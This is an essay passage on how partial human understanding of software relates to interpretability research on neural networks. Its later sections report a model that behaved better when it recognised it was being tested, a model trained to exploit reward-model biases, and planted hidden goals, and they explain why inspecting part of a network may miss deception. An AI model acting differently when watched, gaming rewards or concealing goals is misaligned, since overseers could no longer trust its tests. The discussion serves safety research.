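In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chromium and a version of Linux. Nearly all of them showed a similar pattern of many small losses and a few very large ones. Abandoned files often stayed in the system for a long time without anyone working on them again.

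Rigby and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the same number of randomly chosen developers had left. The real losses differed from the simulated ones, which suggests the people who contribute most are less likely to leave. When they tried to predict who would take over abandoned files, they named the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% for Chromium.

All these figures assume that only the last person to change a line understands it, which Nassif and Robillard acknowledge is a strong assumption. Someone who renames a variable throughout a file is counted as the only person who understands the lines they changed, and reviewers are again not counted. The method is good for finding code that may have nobody to explain it, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge a project has lost.

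Developers who have left are sometimes available later to pass on what they know, according to *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022). The paper summarises Robillard's study, *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, for which he interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies. The 2022 paper also cites a finding that projects with more orphaned code have more defects.

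*Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports interviews with ten people at a national space research centre. Six said their teams lost knowledge about past failures because of frequent turnover. One had joined a team shortly before her senior colleague left, and said that much of the knowledge was "just gone within seconds". But interviewees also complained that documents were scattered over several systems and hard to find unless somebody sent them the link. Organisations can evidently lose a great deal of knowledge even when people have been able to write it down.

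### Comprehension debt

With AI tools, a project can have code that nobody has ever understood, even if none of its developers have left. Comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, is the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for their work. The name extends Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of shipping immature code to borrowing money. A developer who accepts generated code without studying it saves time now but may have to spend that time later, when the code needs repair.

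Researchers don't yet use the term consistently. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) apply it to one person and one task, while other work they discuss applies it to a team's shared understanding or to a decline in people's skills. By their definition, the debt can arise without AI. A newcomer to an old codebase has it, and so does someone who has forgotten their own code. Whether it causes problems depends on what happens to the code later, because nobody needs to understand code that they will delete unchanged.

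### Experiments on understanding AI-assisted code

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar sports application with 3,818 lines of code. The students added the first feature without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as how the application would behave without a certain block.

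The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, and they finished the first part of the feature in half the time when they used Copilot. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.59). Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand the application.

Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew something about the application when they started using Copilot. Qiao and colleagues point out that this should have raised the second comprehension score, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. But it should also have made the second feature easier to add, so the experiment may exaggerate how much Copilot improved performance. The p-value of 0.59 also doesn't show that understanding was the same in both conditions, because a sample of 15 could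 easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

The students who understood more after using Copilot switched from writing code to looking over code about 11 times on average, compared with twice for the others, and spent much less time reading Copilot's answers. Checking code may have helped them understand it, or stronger programmers may simply check more.

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them by reading the code. The last column of the table adjusts for differences between participants and tasks.

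| Code | Faults found | Search time | Seconds per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 89% | 2 min 3 s | 33 |
| Written with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 42 |
| Never seen before | 67% | 4 min 8 s | 87 |

Participants thus understood their AI-assisted code less well than code they had written alone, but much better than unfamiliar code. The chat also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, but participants then took half a minute longer to search for faults and missed more of them.

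The results could be very different for a large system, because each method here was short and participants searched for the faults soon after producing the code. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. That advantage from memory might fade within weeks. Ten participants admitted they checked the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self".

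An agent edits the code directly, so it leaves the programmer less to do than a chatbot does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They compared an agent with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so chatbot users had to write or adapt the code themselves. Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

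All the students then had to extend their websites with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete websites. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the chatbot from the start did better. This comparison is less reliable than the first, because students who built a good website without the agent were probably stronger programmers, and a short background quiz can only partly correct for that. The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type most relevant to maintenance, which asked how a change to the code would affect the website.

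One reason for the lower scores may be that people who use agents read less code. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded 11 students in two 20-minute sessions, one with Copilot's chat and one with an agent in the code editor Cursor. With the chat, the students read code after 62% to 73% of their prompts, depending on whether the project was their own. With the agent, they did so after only 29% to 34%, and usually ran the application instead to see if it worked. (These percentages leave out prompts after which the student checked nothing.)

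The students also wore EEG headsets, which showed no sign that the agent reduced their mental effort. The readings are noisy, and one of the four combinations of tool and project had usable data from only three people. The figures for reading code come from screen recordings, so they don't depend on the headsets. Schutz and colleagues did not test what the students understood.

Running the application can show whether a change works, but not whether it suits the design. Naur attributed the decay of programs to changes that work but don't fit the theory behind the code.

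Experiments on whether using AI reduces programmers' understanding have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 52 developers, in which those who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar library scored lower on a quiz. They cite another with 21 participants that found no major difference. The results probably depend on how much of the work people hand over to the AI. In the Rostock experiment, participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find each fault.

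### Surveys about a comprehension gap

Some of the most alarming claims come from companies that sell a remedy. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), a survey found that AI agents had made debugging, comprehension and maintenance the main bottleneck in software development. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which works on AI tools for finding the causes of software failures. The result may be true, but Undo benefits if customers believe it, so the company had an interest in which questions the survey asked and which answers it publicised.

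Surveys also record what people believe about their work, which can be wrong. Schutz and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People may judge their own understanding somewhat better. In the Rostock experiment, participants who rated their understanding of a method higher found its faults faster. But 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to the code they had written alone and the code they had produced with AI.

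### Holding the design without reading every line

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, argues that a programmer can control a project without reading all its code. His example is Linus Torvalds, who largely stopped writing kernel code early on. In Sanfilippo's account, Torvalds holds the ideas behind the design and discusses with maintainers where each part should go, but doesn't normally read patches line by line. Sanfilippo thinks expert programmers can direct AI agents in the same way, with the agents acting as maintainers. He distinguishes this from vibe coding, in which people describe what they want and leave the rest to the AI.

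The Linux kernel is good evidence that one person can guide a huge system without knowing most of its lines. This doesn't contradict Naur, who wrote that the theory belongs to a team. When Torvalds doesn't know why a driver works a certain way, he can ask a maintainer who may have looked after it for years. He also wrote the first kernel himself, as Sanfilippo wrote much of Redis. It is unclear whether someone who had directed AI agents from the start would develop the same judgement.

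A programmer who directs agents has to ask an agent instead. Naur believed that only people could have a program's theory, but none of the three abilities he listed requires a person. An agent that could explain the code, justify it and extend it in keeping with the design would meet his test. The programmer would then depend on the agent's explanations, and would need to understand at least some of the code to notice when one was wrong.

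## What partial human understanding implies for interpretability

A programmer who doubts an AI agent's explanation of some code can read the code to check it, but the neural network behind the agent has no source code. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn, but not what they learn.

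Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Many hope to detect dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that ordinary tests would miss. Like programmers working on a large codebase, they can examine only part of the system closely.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is about Texas". For each input, every unit, or neuron, in the network takes a value called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, although one neuron per feature would be simpler. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports superposition in tiny networks, one of which represented three features with two neurons.

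A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. For example, a feature for Dallas might activate one for Texas, which then helps produce the answer "Austin".

Enumerative safety is the idea of checking all of a network's features for dangerous ones. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a complete list would be a significant step towards being able to say that certain circuits do not exist. Superposition is the main obstacle because researchers can't list the features just by listing the neurons.

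### A network as a compiled program

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiled program is the version that a computer runs, and it contains instructions but generally no variable names.

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Parameters |
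| Processor that runs them | Architecture, the network's fixed layout |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Olah finds a reason for optimism in the comparison between programs and neural networks. Nobody could learn what a large program does by trying every possible input, but a reverse engineer can study its instructions, which are a finite description of how it handles any input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah points out that people have often managed to understand very large programs, such as operating systems.

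The Linux kernel example supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Torvalds says nobody knows the whole kernel, even though its source code is public. People can work out almost any part when they need to, which is different from understanding all of it at once.

For Olah, the central task is to find the network's equivalent of variables. The statement "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y represent. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but Olah finds the thought of a program without coherent variables much worse. But the NCHNGE mistake suggests that even accurately described variables may not be enough. By analogy, a complete and correctly labelled list of features could leave open what the network does with them. (This is an inference, not a published finding about networks.)

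### How much researchers hope to understand

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can understand a system as complex as an advanced AI model from its parts. They compare the problem to weather prediction, which meteorologists don't do by following every molecule. The model's parameters fill terabytes, so they argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to omit the unusual cases, where risks often arise. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons.

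They also cite the field's record, including a study in which researchers spent months identifying the parts of DeepMind's Chinchilla model involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

A network's size is a convincing reason to doubt that the whole network can be explained briefly, but it doesn't rule out useful partial understanding. Programmers successfully change large codebases that nobody can summarise in a paragraph. The objection that partial understanding misses unusual cases is harder to answer, because programmers who read only what seems relevant do miss interactions with distant code.

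Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend partial understanding tied to a specific task in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. After disappointing progress towards complete reverse engineering, their team at Google DeepMind no longer pursues it as its main goal. Their leading example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed a pattern of activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what was happening.

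This resembles the as-needed strategy in programming and has the same main weakness. Suppressing a pattern may have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues consider a core difficulty to be verifying that behaviour changed because the model was less aware of the test. They see complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and want work on it to continue. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

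Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replies that a safety method nobody understands may stop working without warning. He compares complete understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions a programmer didn't know they were making. He also sees progress since 2022, when researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. More recent work explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but this relied on training new networks to have few connections. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

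The disagreement continued in 2026. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* sets out the objection that the ambitious programme isn't delivering, with the pragmatic turn as evidence. On the other side, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the pragmatic view appealing but "quietly broken". Barez and colleagues treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate research programmes with different purposes. They say defenders of the ambitious programme think only full understanding can rule out hidden failures.

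### Letting AI do the reading

Some defenders of complete reverse engineering expect AI to do much of the work. One commenter on Gao's essay judged research directions by where they might lead after ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) thought automation might prove necessary but preferred human analysis if possible, partly because people would have to trust the model that did the auditing.

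AI agents can now form and test hypotheses about a network's parts. But *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) warns that automated explanations may rest on correlations and that checking them takes substantial resources. It is also hard to tell whether an agent is right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), agents' explanations of circuits appeared to agree with those of human experts, but a closer look revealed deeper problems with evaluating agents by this comparison.

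One solution is to test agents on circuits whose correct explanation is already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does this with circuits derived from programs in a language called RASP. According to the paper, the problem remains for circuits that arise in training, which are the ones that matter for safety.

Automated tools can therefore examine more features than the few hundred a person can read before tiring, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the tools' reports.

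### Full access to a microprocessor

Researchers can observe and change every number in a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much such access helps by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with how the chip actually works.

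The simulation included all 3,510 of the processor's transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording removed them one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Transistors do small, general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, so knowing which games need a transistor reveals little about its job. Someone who didn't know the chip might wrongly conclude that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

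Recordings of transistor activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Other analyses correctly identified signals such as the processor's clock. But none of the analyses recovered the basic account students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and activates the circuits that carry it out.

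The experiment is good evidence that complete data and precise interventions don't produce understanding on their own. It doesn't prove that a complex system can't be understood from its parts, because engineers can explain this processor down to its transistors. Jonas and Kording also tested only the start of three games. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one simple operation.

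Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers know the chip's modules, whereas nobody knows the brain's. The same problem applies to neural networks, although interpretability researchers try to find meaningful features before they interpret the connections. The methods in this experiment did not include that step.

### What attribution graphs explain

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network's features contributed to one answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate the original's neurons. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced one another and the answer, removed those with little influence and grouped related features by hand. They then checked the graphs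 by changing features in the original model.

The researchers had the model complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step was not the only route to the answer.

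Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures their success on prompts they chose, by their own judgment, not how much of the model they understood. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also included errors that the features couldn't explain, and the researchers took as given how the model moved information between words.

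The tools have improved since then. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups features and describes the groups in words, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. Its experiments also trace the model's own neurons instead of the features of a replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, though its graphs still contain unexplained errors. These advances make the graphs easier to read and useful for more kinds of network, but each graph doesn't necessarily explain more. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scale among the open problems in November 2026.

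### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Programmers studying an unfamiliar codebase usually have names, intended modules and people to ask. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes how engineers turn a design into source code and then into a compiled program, while training turns a goal directly into parameters. An interpretability researcher is therefore looking for something like source code that nobody ever wrote, whereas someone who reverse engineers a compiled program tries to recover source code that once existed.

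Researchers have to invent names for features, usually by looking at examples of text that activate them. Like beacons in code, these labels suggest a purpose that the reader still has to check. The AI Frontiers essay describes a study of the language model BERT in which a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different set of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds.

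Networks also lack folders that reflect a designer's idea of the main parts, but they may have their own organisation. Olah gives the example of neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. A reader could learn these neurons as a family instead of one by one.

The lack of people to ask may matter most. A developer puzzled by a Linux driver can often ask its maintainer, but in Naur's terms, a trained network is like a program whose theory no team ever had. Neither Naur nor the interpretability researchers draw this comparison. The network's developers can explain the training procedure, but not why a particular circuit works as it does. Researchers can save copies of a network during training to see when a mechanism appeared, and can estimate which training documents influenced an answer. Like a change history, these records help to show where something came from,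 but they don't give a reason for its design.

Networks have advantages too. Researchers with access to the parameters can inspect every activation, repeat a computation exactly and easily change any part. Programmers can do much the same with ordinary software, so these are advantages over brains more than over programs. But a network usually keeps working after someone changes a few of its numbers, while deleting a line of code may stop a program from running. This makes experiments on networks easy to perform but harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues point out that when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can compensate. An important part may therefore look unnecessary.

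### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Partial reading can show where a behaviour arises. The California experiment is evidence that the model used the Texas features for that prompt, even if little is known about the rest of the network. Lindsey and colleagues describe such cases as existence proofs.

In another case, they studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. After listing some law schools, the model urged the user to vote in 56% of its continuations and recommended calling 9-1-1, the emergency number, in 42%. When they suppressed the features linked to these biases, the figures fell to 0% and 6%, which shows that the features contributed to the behaviour.

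Showing that a set of features is the only cause is much harder, because it means showing that nothing else in the network has the same effect. For example, the same model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Suppressing the bias features changed its answer to vegetables, but the graph showed stronger influences that did not depend on those features.

Claims about safety are often claims of absence too, such as that a model has no hidden goal. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that behavioural tests cannot establish them, because they only limit what a model does in the test environment. Reading part of a network has a similar weakness, which a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose that researchers inspect a random fifth of a network's many parts and always recognise a danger when they see it. If the danger lies in a single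 part, they find it with a probability of 0.2. If it comes from an interaction and they have to see both parts to recognise it, the probability is:

```
0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
```

To have a 95% chance of seeing both, they would have to inspect about 97.5% of the parts.

Given the same numbers, a failed search proves little. If researchers thought there was a 10% chance of such a danger, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 8.2% for a danger in a single part and 9.6% for one that arises from an interaction. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude, without giving numbers, that if their methods found no problems, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

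A network may contain several copies of a mechanism. If a dangerous part had ten independent copies, inspecting a random fifth of the network would reveal at least one of them about 89% of the time. Real searches are guided, which can improve those odds. Programmers can often leave most of the code unread because they know from their task what to look for, but someone checking a network for a hidden goal may have no symptom to start from.

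Enumerative safety would avoid the sampling problem by covering every feature. Reading 30 million labels at one per second would take one person about four years of full-time work, which is feasible for a team and easy for an AI system. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. A program could discard pairs with no connection, but it would still need a way to recognise dangerous combinations. For example, a model might deceive a user by combining individually harmless features for the true answer, the user's beliefs and what the user wants to hear. The list would also omit anything the features don't explain.

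Software tools can sometimes show that something is absent from a program without anyone reading all the code. For example, a development environment can report any remaining references to a deleted variable because the programming language defines what a reference is. No such definition exists for deception, which is a human concept, like reserving an airline seat. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering even one question about a network perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer.

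Researchers can at least measure how often their searches succeed. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and teams that did not know the goal tried to discover it by different methods. Repeating this with many models would give a detection rate for each method. A developer could then report that a method that finds, say, 60% of planted goals found none in a new model. That would be more informative than reporting that the model has no hidden goal, although naturally arising goals may be harder to find than planted ones. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* similarly argues that if researchers can't make mechanistic evidence reproducible enough, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support instead of accepting weaker evidence for them.
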